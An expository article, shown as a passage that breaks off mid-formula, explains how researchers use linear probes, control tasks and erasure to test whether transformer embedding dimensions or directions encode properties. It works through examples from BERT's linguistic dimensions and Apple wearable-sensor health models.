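# Whether the dimensions of transformer embeddings correspond to real-world properties, and how probing tests it

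## Dimensions, directions and probes

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an input, such as a word, a patient's record, an X-ray or a week of heart-rate readings. The model uses this list in its later computation, and anyone with access to the model's internals can read it. Researchers ask whether the numbers correspond to properties a person could name, such as a patient's age, a blood value or a city's latitude. They usually test this by probing. They collect the model's embeddings for inputs where the property's value is already recorded, then train a simple statistical model to predict that value from the embedding.

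Much of this work concerns transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words in a text, patches of an image, cells of a table) and gives each token a starting vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector further and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into its output, such as a probability for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore read a token's embedding at the start, before attention has added any context, after each middle layer, and at the output. To get a single embedding for a whole input, they commonly average the vectors of its tokens or take the vector of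 one chosen token.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers seven language models with public weights, whose internal vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. How well a vector works also depends on which layer it comes from, and the last layer is often not the best. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all the layers of three models on a large set of embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some middle layer outperforms the final one, by 2% to 16% on average.

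A dimension, or coordinate, is one numbered position in the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that in large language models it seems rare for a single unit to match one clean property. An embedding's dimensions therefore probably can't be read like the columns of a spreadsheet, with dimension 17 as age and dimension 18 as blood pressure. The paper also describes clearer matches in older image-recognition networks, where researchers found single units that respond to curves at a particular angle and to little else.

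### Three claims about age

The statement "this embedding contains the patient's age" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The coordinate claim is that a single dimension measures the property, for example, that dimension 17 measures age. To support it, a researcher has to show that the value in dimension 17 tracks age, and that it stays the same when age is constant and other things about the patient vary. The researcher must test this on different patients from those used to select dimension 17, because embeddings have so many dimensions that one will always appear to track age. Among 4,096 dimensions of pure noise, measured on 100 people, the strongest correlation with age will typically be about 0.37, positive or negative.

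The direction claim is that some weighted combination of dimensions predicts the property. If the embedding is a vector h and the weights are a vector w, the embedding's value along the direction w is the dot product w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d, where d is the number of dimensions. The coordinate claim is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. The evidence for the direction claim is accurate prediction on new patients, together with checks that the accuracy comes from the embedding rather than the fitting procedure, and from age rather than something correlated with age.

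The use claim is that the model's output depends on that direction. Even accurate prediction cannot establish this, because the model may carry information that no later computation uses. Testing the claim requires an intervention, in which researchers change the embedding along the direction and check whether the output changes as it would for a different age.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the direction claim, which they call "representation formation", from the use claim, which they call "representation use", and find that the literature often conflates the two. They argue that neither claim can be tested without specifying a model, a layer, a property and a set of inputs. In their formal version of the direction claim, a property is linearly represented if some set of weights brings the expected prediction error, on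 inputs drawn from the specified distribution, below a tolerance fixed beforehand.

A probe's result can depend on how researchers define the property. In one case from the survey, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", on the same kind of embeddings, reached 99%, because the embeddings represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

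### Two properties in two dimensions

A small example with invented numbers shows how far apart the coordinate claim and the direction claim can lie. Let a be a patient's age and b the patient's blood pressure, both standardised, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose, unrealistically, that the two are independent. A model computes the two-dimensional embedding

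h = (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b).

Neither dimension is age. The correlation of dimension 1 with age is 0.6 and that of dimension 2 is −0.8, while their correlations with blood pressure are 0.8 and 0.6. But take the weights w = (0.6, −0.8):

0.6(0.6a + 0.8b) − 0.8(−0.8a + 0.6b) = 0.36a + 0.48b + 0.64a − 0.48b = a.

The blood-pressure terms cancel and age comes out exactly. Three patients make it concrete.

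| Patient | Age a | Blood pressure b | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Value along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

For patient A the embedding is (0.5, −1.5), and the probe returns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.5, the correct age. Patient B is the same age but has different values in both dimensions. Patients A and C have the same value in dimension 2, although A is well above the average age and C is exactly average. Dimension 2 has a correlation of −0.8 with age, but more than a third of its variance (0.36, the square of 0.6) is blood pressure. A researcher who screened the dimensions one by one might well see the strong correlation and wrongly conclude that dimension 2 encodes age. The perfect probe therefore fully supports the direction claim even though the coordinate claim is false.

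The weights can mislead in the same way. Dimension 2 has the larger weight in w, but this does not mean that the model stores age there. The weight on dimension 1 cancels the blood pressure that dimension 2 adds to the prediction, and the prediction fails without that weight.

Elhage and colleagues give a general argument that a model can mix properties across the dimensions of its embeddings without affecting its outputs. Suppose we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse of M. The two changes cancel, so the model gives exactly the same outputs, but every dimension now holds something different. The example above is the pair (a, b) after such a change, in this case a rotation. Elhage and colleagues say that this kind of embedding has no privileged basis, meaning that its axes are no more special than any other set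 of directions. The units inside an MLP are different because the network applies a non-linear function to each of them separately, which encourages properties to line up with individual units. The argument removes the reason to expect named dimensions in an embedding, but it doesn't prove that there are none, since details of a model's design and training can still single out particular coordinates.

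### More properties than dimensions

The example had room for both properties, but real models may have to represent far more properties than they have dimensions. To study how a network could do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them, varying how often each property was present. When all five were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important properties a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

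This arrangement is called superposition, and it causes interference between properties. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one property is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 instead of 0. The network can tolerate or filter out such errors as long as few properties are present at once. Crowding is much less severe with more dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

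If there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot each have their own dimension, and single dimensions become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in the MLP of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the MLP's activity using a few active features from a large learned set.

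However, polysemantic dimensions do not prove superposition. In the two-property example, both dimensions respond to both properties, but there is no superposition because there are as many dimensions as properties and the two directions are at right angles. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case, where the properties' directions are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the units, among several in which one phenomenon occurs without the other.

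In the autumn of 2026, researchers began actively disputing how common superposition is in trained networks. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic units in image models. After ordinary improvements to the architecture of such a model, with its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each MLP unit adds to the output. They found a unit adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results support interpreting MLP units individually, but they apply only weakly to the dimensions of an embedding, which lack the unit-by-unit non-linear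 step that MLP units have.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Since the direction is unknown in advance, one has to estimate it from data. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, sets out the framework that most studies follow. With a linear probe the work goes like this:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the later steps can alter its embeddings.
2. Run it on a set of inputs and save the embedding of each one at a chosen layer, along with the ground truth, the independently known value of the property.
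3. Split the inputs into a training set and a test set.
4. Fit the probe on the training set.
5. Score its predictions on the test set.

For a numeric property such as age the probe is normally a ridge regression. Write hᵢ for the embedding of patient i and yᵢ for the recorded age. Ridge regression picks the weights w and the constant c that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − c)² + λ‖w‖².

The sum is the ordinary squared error. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ, using only the training data. If H is the matrix with one training embedding per row, and both H and y have had their averages subtracted, the solution is w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is needed because embeddings often have more dimensions than there are patients. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 patients, a regression without a penalty can almost always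 reproduce the training ages perfectly. It could fit random numbers equally well if they replaced the ages, so its score on the training set doesn't show whether the embeddings contain information about age.

For a yes-or-no property such as the presence of a disease, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It computes the same weighted sum and turns it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)).

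The score for numeric properties is usually R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the mean age in the test set. Perfect predictions give 1, and giving everyone the mean age gives 0. On new data R² can fall below 0, when the probe does worse than the mean. It helps to translate the figure back into years. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, an R² of 0.75 still leaves a typical error of 5 years, because the error shrinks only with the square root of 1 − R².

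For yes-or-no properties, many studies report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible ill-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.5. When a disease is rare, a probe that gives everyone the same low score has high accuracy, but its AUC is still 0.5.

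A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the property may be missing from the embedding or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Lee and colleagues list several properties of the second kind, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a failed linear probe therefore shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer.

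### Checks on the score

Belinkov asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. Readers can't judge this from the score alone, and most of the review is about what to compare it with.

A probe's accuracy can be compared with the same probe's accuracy on control labels, which have no real property behind them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang use the term selectivity for the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

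Their linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can learn non-linear patterns, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the non-linear one could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. This is the main reason linear probes have become the default, although even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

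Belinkov notes that these control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to extend them to other properties. For a property like age, the nearest equivalent is to shuffle the recorded ages among the patients and fit the probe again. The R² on held-out patients should then be about zero or negative.

If the control score is clearly above zero, a likely cause is that the same patient appears on both sides of the split. When each patient contributes several recordings, a probe can learn to recognise individuals and reproduce their ages from the training data, just as a probe on words can reproduce random tags. Holding out whole groups prevents this, because all of a patient's recordings, or all the cities of one country, then fall on the same side.

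A baseline tests whether something simpler than the model would have done as well. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on simpler features, such as raw measurements or static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Another common baseline is a copy of the model with random weights, though Belinkov reports that probes extract a significant amount of information even from such copies. If the probe does as well on the baseline as on the embedding, the property was easy to read from the input, and the model's training contributed little to the result.

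Confounders are third variables that account for the link between embedding and property. If age and blood pressure in the example correlated at 0.5, and the embedding contained only blood pressure, a probe for age would still reach an R² of 0.25 on properly held-out patients, and zero with shuffled labels. One way to rule this out is to compare only cases that have the same value of the confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the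 other, so they used information other than position. Another method, conditional probing, gives the probe the confounder alongside the embedding and measures the gain over using the confounder alone.

None of these checks tests the claim that the model uses the property, which requires an intervention. The most common intervention is erasure, which removes a direction from the embeddings so that a linear probe can no longer read the property. For a direction w of length 1, erasure subtracts the embedding's component along w, giving h′ = h − (w·h)w. Patient A's embedding changes from (0.5, −1.5) to (−0.4, −0.3). The blood pressure probe still gives the correct value of −0.5, but the age probe now gives 0, as it would for a patient of any age. If the model's output stays the same after erasure, age along this direction was not contributing to it.

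Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Belinkov contrasts two studies. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states, which improved its handling of subject–verb agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech and found that erasing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much.

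Erasure can also fail without anyone noticing. An embedding may encode a property more than once, so deleting one probe's direction leaves the other copies in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest case, an embedding (y, y), where a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate after the first is deleted. In small models that had learned to track nested brackets or keep a running parity count, a new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case that Jiang checked. The model's performance after the deletion therefore didn't show whether it needed the property. Following Elazar and colleagues, Jiang instead deletes a direction, fits a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain, so the result has to be compared with deleting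 an equal number of random directions. In two pretrained models, the full erasure removed 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while the random deletions removed less than 3%.

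## Linguistic properties in BERT's individual dimensions

Few studies test the coordinate claim directly. Karwa and Singh (2025) do so in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, where they look for single dimensions whose values change with negation, tense and other properties of English sentences. They mainly study BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Its vectors have 768 dimensions. They repeat the analysis on two other small language models, GPT-2 and MPNet.

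### Sentence pairs and scores

Karwa and Singh isolate a property by comparing sentences that differ in little else. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of nine properties. Negation pairs add "not", and tense pairs change a verb such as "flows" to "flowed". Factuality pairs turn "is" into "could be", and intensifier pairs add a word such as "surprisingly". Polarity pairs reverse the meaning with an antonym, such as "failed" for "passed". The other pairs swap "the" for "a", an exact number for a word like "several", an active sentence for a passive one, or a word for its synonym. The order within a pair is fixed; for example, the negated sentence always comes second. A tenth set, of unrelated sentences, serves as a control, and the whole collection is called LDSP-10. A sentence's embedding is the average of its token vectors at BERT's last layer.

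Karwa and Singh then apply three tests to each dimension:

- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a consistent shift between the two sentences. It takes the 1,000 differences in the dimension's value, ranks them by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If there is no consistent shift, this sum will be close to half the total. The further it is from half, the smaller the p-value.
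- Mutual information measures how much a dimension's value, sorted into one of ten bins, reveals about whether a sentence is the first or second of its pair.
- Recursive feature elimination trains a logistic regression on all the dimensions, drops those with the smallest weights and trains again, until 20 are left.

The three results go into one score for each dimension and property:

EDI = 0.6P + 0.2M + 0.2R.

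P is the negative logarithm of the Wilcoxon p-value, M is the mutual information, and R is the size of the regression weight, or zero for a dimension that the elimination dropped. Karwa and Singh first rescale each to run from 0 to 1. They call the combined result the Embedding Dimension Impact score in the published version and the Embedding Dimension Importance score in an earlier one.

To check the scores, they train a logistic regression to tell the first sentence from the second using only the top-scoring dimension, then the top two, and so on. They stop when the accuracy reaches 95% of the accuracy with all the dimensions.

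| Property | BERT: accuracy with all dimensions | BERT: top dimensions needed for about 95% of that | BERT: accuracy with the top dimensions | GPT-2: dimensions needed | MPNet: dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 99.8% | 4 | 98.3% | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity | 97.8% | 8 | 97.0% | 28 | 6 |
| Quantity | 100% | 9 | 95.0% | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | 99.3% | 11 | 93.3% | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | 99.8% | 11 | 94.0% | 76 | 17 |
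| Intensifier | 99.3% | 19 | 98.7% | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness | 94.5% | 25 | 89.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Voice | 100% | 30 | 96.7% | 1 | 263 |
| Synonym | 74.0% | 392 | 70.3% | 26 | 7 |

In BERT, a few dozen dimensions or fewer are enough for every property except synonymy. The 100 lowest-scoring dimensions do much worse, with accuracies between 46% and 64%. But the number of dimensions a property needs varies widely between models. Voice takes 30 in BERT, one in GPT-2 and 263 in MPNet.

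The synonym row is weak evidence about synonymy. Either synonym could come first, so the labels had no meaning, as Karwa and Singh acknowledge. If the order were arbitrary, the classifier should have been right half the time. Its 74% accuracy suggests that the order was not quite arbitrary, perhaps because Gemini tended to write the more common word first.

### Does dimension 544 measure negation?

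Dimension 544 has BERT's highest score for negation, 0.9987 out of 1, and its values tend to be higher in negated sentences. A score near 1 seems to mean that a dimension ranked first among the dimensions for its property, even if the property had only a weak effect. For the unrelated control sentences, the Wilcoxon test gave every dimension the same p-value, but the top score was still 0.37, almost the full 0.4 that the other two tests can contribute. The top synonym dimension scored 0.88, about as much as the top intensifier dimension (0.89), although the Wilcoxon test found no meaningful shift between synonyms.

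The p-value, which dominates the score, also depends on the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.002.

The top-ten lists for the nine properties are mostly different. Seven dimensions appear on two lists, including 544, which is sixth for synonyms, whereas random lists would share four or five. The lists would differ even if no dimension were specialised for a particular property. If negation moved every embedding along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, the largest component of that direction would typically be about 3.3 times the root-mean-square component. The top 11 components would hold about 11% of the squared length, compared with 1.4% for 11 average components. Tense would have a different random direction, and so a mostly different top 11. Distinct lists are therefore compatible with both the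 coordinate claim and the direction claim.

A dimension that shifts with negation may also be responding to sentence length, because adding "not" makes a sentence longer. Adding an intensifier, replacing "is" with "could be" and switching to the passive also make sentences longer. BERT's sentence embeddings carry a lot of information about length. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) used a probe to sort sentences into six length classes from the same kind of averaged last-layer vector, and it reached an AUC of 0.973. The control pairs can't rule out this explanation, because the second of two unrelated sentences is as likely to be shorter as longer.

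Length is less of a concern for tense, but another result counts against tense having special dimensions. Karwa and Singh also tested each property using the top 25 dimensions for each of the others. For tense, the best of these sets came from the control pairs and reached 91.5%, close to the 94.0% reached by tense's own top 11 dimensions. The control sentences had no systematic difference, so their top dimensions were close to an arbitrary choice. Information about tense must therefore be spread widely over the vector. Negation's dimensions reached 89.5% on polarity, which Karwa and Singh attribute to the similarity of the two properties, but similarity can't explain the control result. Random sets of dimensions would have been a fairer baseline than the 100 lowest-scoring ones.

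The experiment gives good evidence for the direction claim, since weighted combinations of BERT's dimensions separate most of the pairs almost perfectly. The coordinate claim is unsupported for dimension 544 and every other BERT dimension tested, because none has been shown to track its property without also responding to other changes in the sentence.

### Rankings and the probes behind them

Researchers had already been ranking the dimensions of language models, which they often call neurons, for several years. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) ranked them with probes and reported that some word classes, such as interjections, depend on few neurons, while others, such as verbs, are spread over many. Researchers usually checked a ranking by retraining the same probe on only the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing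 Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this check doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe.

They separated the effect of the ranking from that of the probe by combining rankings and probes from different methods. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe. Another came from a probe that assumes each dimension follows a bell curve, and adds the most useful dimension at each step. A third needed no probe and ordered the dimensions by the difference between the average embeddings of, for example, singular and plural words. They tested these on a multilingual BERT in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of the combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The bell-curve probe was often more accurate than the linear one, but it was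 less selective, and so more prone to memorising words.

This matters for the EDI score because logistic regression helps produce the ranking and is also used to evaluate it. But most of the score comes from the Wilcoxon test, which needs no probe and resembles the ranking by average differences. That ranking usually did worse than the others when Antverg and Belinkov scored it with probes, but it was the best at finding dimensions that the model uses.

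To test whether the model uses the top-ranked dimensions, the researchers changed them and looked at which word it then predicted. Setting dimensions to zero was uninformative. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. Errors became common after they had zeroed 600 to 700, but most were nonsensical punctuation. With this much redundancy, an unchanged output after deleting one dimension is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

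Shifting the dimensions towards the average for another grammatical value worked better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 dimensions, and in 37% of cases the model predicted the same word in a different gender. Zeroing the same 50 produced errors in only 1% of cases, and none of those errors changed only the gender. When they ranked dimensions by average differences, the effect levelled off after 30 to 80 dimensions in the English and Spanish examples they tabulate. The model was using the grammatical information, which was spread across a sizeable group of dimensions.

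Karwa and Singh cite this work but leave interventions to future research, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that BERT uses the linguistic information its dimensions encode.

### A meaning that changes with the dataset

A more informal way to find out what a neuron measures is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that this can produce an illusion in BERT. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) explains that a neuron seems to encode one concept in one dataset but entirely unrelated concepts in others. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and partly to the small part of all possible sentences that any ordinary collection of text covers. They saw the same effect for weighted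 combinations of neurons, so a direction needs testing on several datasets as much as a single dimension does.

The sentences in LDSP-10 cover a narrow range of text. They are short, one model generated all of them, and Karwa and Singh say that simplistic and repetitive output was hard to avoid. It is unknown whether dimension 544 would respond to negation in novels or court judgments.

Since these warnings, much of the field has moved from studying individual dimensions to studying learned directions, including sparse autoencoder features, and has relied more on interventions. Claims about single MLP units, such as those reported to track place and time in Llama-2, need the same test on varied text.

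### When a numbered dimension can be special

The argument for arbitrary axes, in which one matrix mixes an embedding's dimensions and its inverse undoes the mixing, needs a restriction. Normalisation, the step that rescales a token's vector before a layer reads it, generally rules out matrices that stretch the vector, but it can allow rotation. *SliceGPT* (2024) calls this property computational invariance, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact derivation. Let a block of the model compute

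F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x),

where x is the embedding, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and σ is the non-linear step. Take any rotation matrix Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ, and W_out by QW_out. The non-linear step then receives

W_in QᵀQx = W_in x,

exactly what it received before. The block's output becomes QF(x), and adding it to the embedding gives Q(x + F(x)), the old result in rotated form. The next block can undo the rotation in the same way. The common normalisation RMSNorm, without per-dimension scales, divides a vector by the root mean square of its values, which rotation leaves unchanged.

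Engineers use this in practice. *RSQ* (2025) rotates language models with random matrices, which leaves their output unchanged. The rotation removes extreme weights, so the models are easier to store at low precision.

This result applies less well to BERT. *QuaRot* (2024) states it for models that normalise the vector before each block. BERT normalises after adding the block's output, then multiplies each dimension by its own learned scale. This scaling acts on the vector that Karwa and Singh analyse, and an arbitrary rotation would not preserve its elementwise form. BERT's axes could therefore be special to some degree, but that doesn't mean any of them measures negation.

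Even in models that allow rotation, some axes stand out. Tim Dettmers found that a few dimensions of large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other dimension. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over many of them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 dimensions. They measured the effect by kurtosis, which is 3 for values from a bell curve and higher when there are extreme values. The kurtosis of the model's embeddings was far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

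Replacing the normalisation with one that treats all axes alike did not remove the outliers. Rotating the model's weights after training barely affected its performance, so it did not need its original axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the outliers came from Adam, the standard algorithm for training these models. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, using that weight's past gradients, so its results, unlike those of ordinary gradient descent, depend on the axes in which the weights are written.

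Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, but how it does so remains unclear. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) argues that existing theory does not capture Adam's sensitivity to the choice of axes. A dimension counts as an outlier only because of the size of its values, which does not show whether it represents anything nameable.

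Dimension numbers do not carry over between training runs either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional embeddings, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the middle and later layers of another worse than a constant guess. After McCann rotated the second copy's embeddings to fit the first, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

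Such a failure could also occur if the copies had the same meaningful dimensions in a different order. The fitted rotation would then be close to a reshuffling of the axes. McCann found it only about 7% closer to the best reshuffling than to no change at all, which is what a random rotation would give. This comparison could easily miss a few shared outlier dimensions, so it does not contradict the findings about Adam. Rotation also does not explain all of the difference between copies, since even after it, the activity of individual autoencoder features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between them. The models are small, and McCann did not test large ones. But if the result holds for BERT, there is no reason to expect dimension 544 to serve the same function after retraining.

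### Why directions might be favoured

If numbered dimensions are mostly arbitrary, the success of linear probes needs another explanation. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose one based on how transformers use their own embeddings. The final layer computes the score of each possible next word as a dot product with the embedding, and attention passes information between tokens through matrices. Suppose the model computes a property, such as whether a text is about France, as w·h, where h is the embedding and the weights w are the same in every context. If two contexts require the same value of w·h, their embeddings can differ only at right angles to w. The property therefore has the same direction in every context.

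The argument applies to directions in general and gives no reason to prefer the axes, because rotating h and w together leaves w·h unchanged. It is also weaker than the paper's phrase "architectural necessity" suggests, because the theorem covers only properties that a linear read-out can recover, which assumes most of the conclusion. Whether a model reads negation or age this way remains an empirical question, and Saurez and colleagues note that properties that act through attention's non-linear weighting may not follow the rule.

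Their experiments give the idea some support. They trained a two-layer transformer, with a non-linear output network instead of the usual linear one, to do division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same embeddings reached only about 20%. In some runs, however, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A model with a non-linear output network can therefore solve the task whether or not its embeddings are linearly readable.

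Saurez and colleagues also trained a linear transformation to separate January, March and the other odd-numbered months from one another, then applied it to the even-numbered months. In their plots, examples of the unseen months cluster around the right month names, so the transformation seems to have captured something that the months share. They give no accuracy for this test, which makes it hard to judge how much the training added. Because the transformation combines many dimensions, the test neither supports nor undermines the coordinate claim.

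## Age, body mass and illness in wearable-sensor embeddings

McCann found that dimensions with the same number did not match between copies of a small language model, although a rotation aligned much of the copies' content. Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues at Apple (2026) made a similar comparison in *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, using models that process heartbeats instead of text. They knew each person's age, sex, body mass and reported illnesses, so they could also check whether the content the models shared corresponded to these traits.

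### Three models of the same wrists

The recordings come from Apple Watch wearers in the Apple Heart and Movement Study. The watch measures the pulse by shining green light into the skin, and it measures motion with an accelerometer. Each of the three models was trained on about 20 million one-minute recordings from about 172,000 participants, without health labels. Two of the models, a transformer and a convolutional network, take pulse recordings as input. The third, also a transformer, takes motion recordings.

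Abbaspourazad, Mishra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation* that the watch records pulse and motion at the same time, in minutes when the wearer is barely moving. The accelerometer then picks up the tiny movements that each heartbeat causes in the body. The motion model's input therefore contains a second trace of the same heartbeats and very little walking or running.

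Every model turns a one-minute recording into 256 numbers. Katuwal and colleagues averaged these over all of a person's recordings, which gave one embedding per person per model. They worked with 30,000 people whom the models had not seen in training, and used 80% of them to fit their methods and the rest to score them. There were 23 yes-or-no targets:

- eight groups of illnesses, such as heart disease, mental illness and sleep problems;
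- sex, three age bands and four bands of body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared);
- seven blood types, which should not be readable from either sensor.

Earlier work at Apple supported the claim that properties correspond to directions within a single model's embeddings. Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals*, fitted ridge regressions to the averaged embeddings of a convolutional model of pulse signals. For people not used in the fitting, the age predictions were off by 3.19 years on average, and the AUC for sex was 0.993.

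Those figures depended heavily on the training method. The model learned to give similar embeddings to paired recordings and different embeddings to the rest. The age error was 3.19 years when each pair was two different minutes from the same person, and 6.60 years when it was two distorted copies of the same minute. Learning to recognise people probably leads a model to encode properties that stay the same from day to day, such as age and sex.

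Nobody outside Apple can check these numbers, because the data and the models are closed. Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) doubt them in *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*. They trained networks on pulse recordings from 170,624 people in the UK Biobank, and their best age error was 5.24 years, against 6.98 for always guessing the mean. The results are only loosely comparable, since each of those recordings is a single pulse from a finger, while Apple averages many minutes from a wrist. *Physiological Waveform Features Based Aging Clocks Associate with Cardiovascular Disease* also reports a larger error than Apple's, 5.90 years from clinical pulse recordings. But *BCG-FM* (2026), a model from the company Eight Sleep, reaches an error of 3.26 years, with an R² of 0.777, from nightly recordings by a sensor in the bed. This makes an error of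 about three years more believable, but it doesn't directly confirm Apple's result, because BCG-FM predicts age with a second transformer and not a linear probe.

### Four ways to line up two models

The simplest comparison pairs dimensions by position, such as dimension 17 of one model with dimension 17 of the other. Katuwal and colleagues found correlations near zero between these pairs. This is weak evidence against the coordinate claim, because the two models could have the same meaningful dimensions in a different order.

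To match the two models' dimensions one to one, Katuwal and colleagues first correlated every dimension of one model with every dimension of the other, across the same people. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, to find the pairing that uses each dimension once and has the largest total correlation, ignoring signs. Where a matched pair had a negative correlation, they flipped the sign of one dimension.

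Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) drops the idea that dimensions must pair with dimensions. It looks for weights u for one model and v for the other that maximise

corr(H₁u, H₂v),

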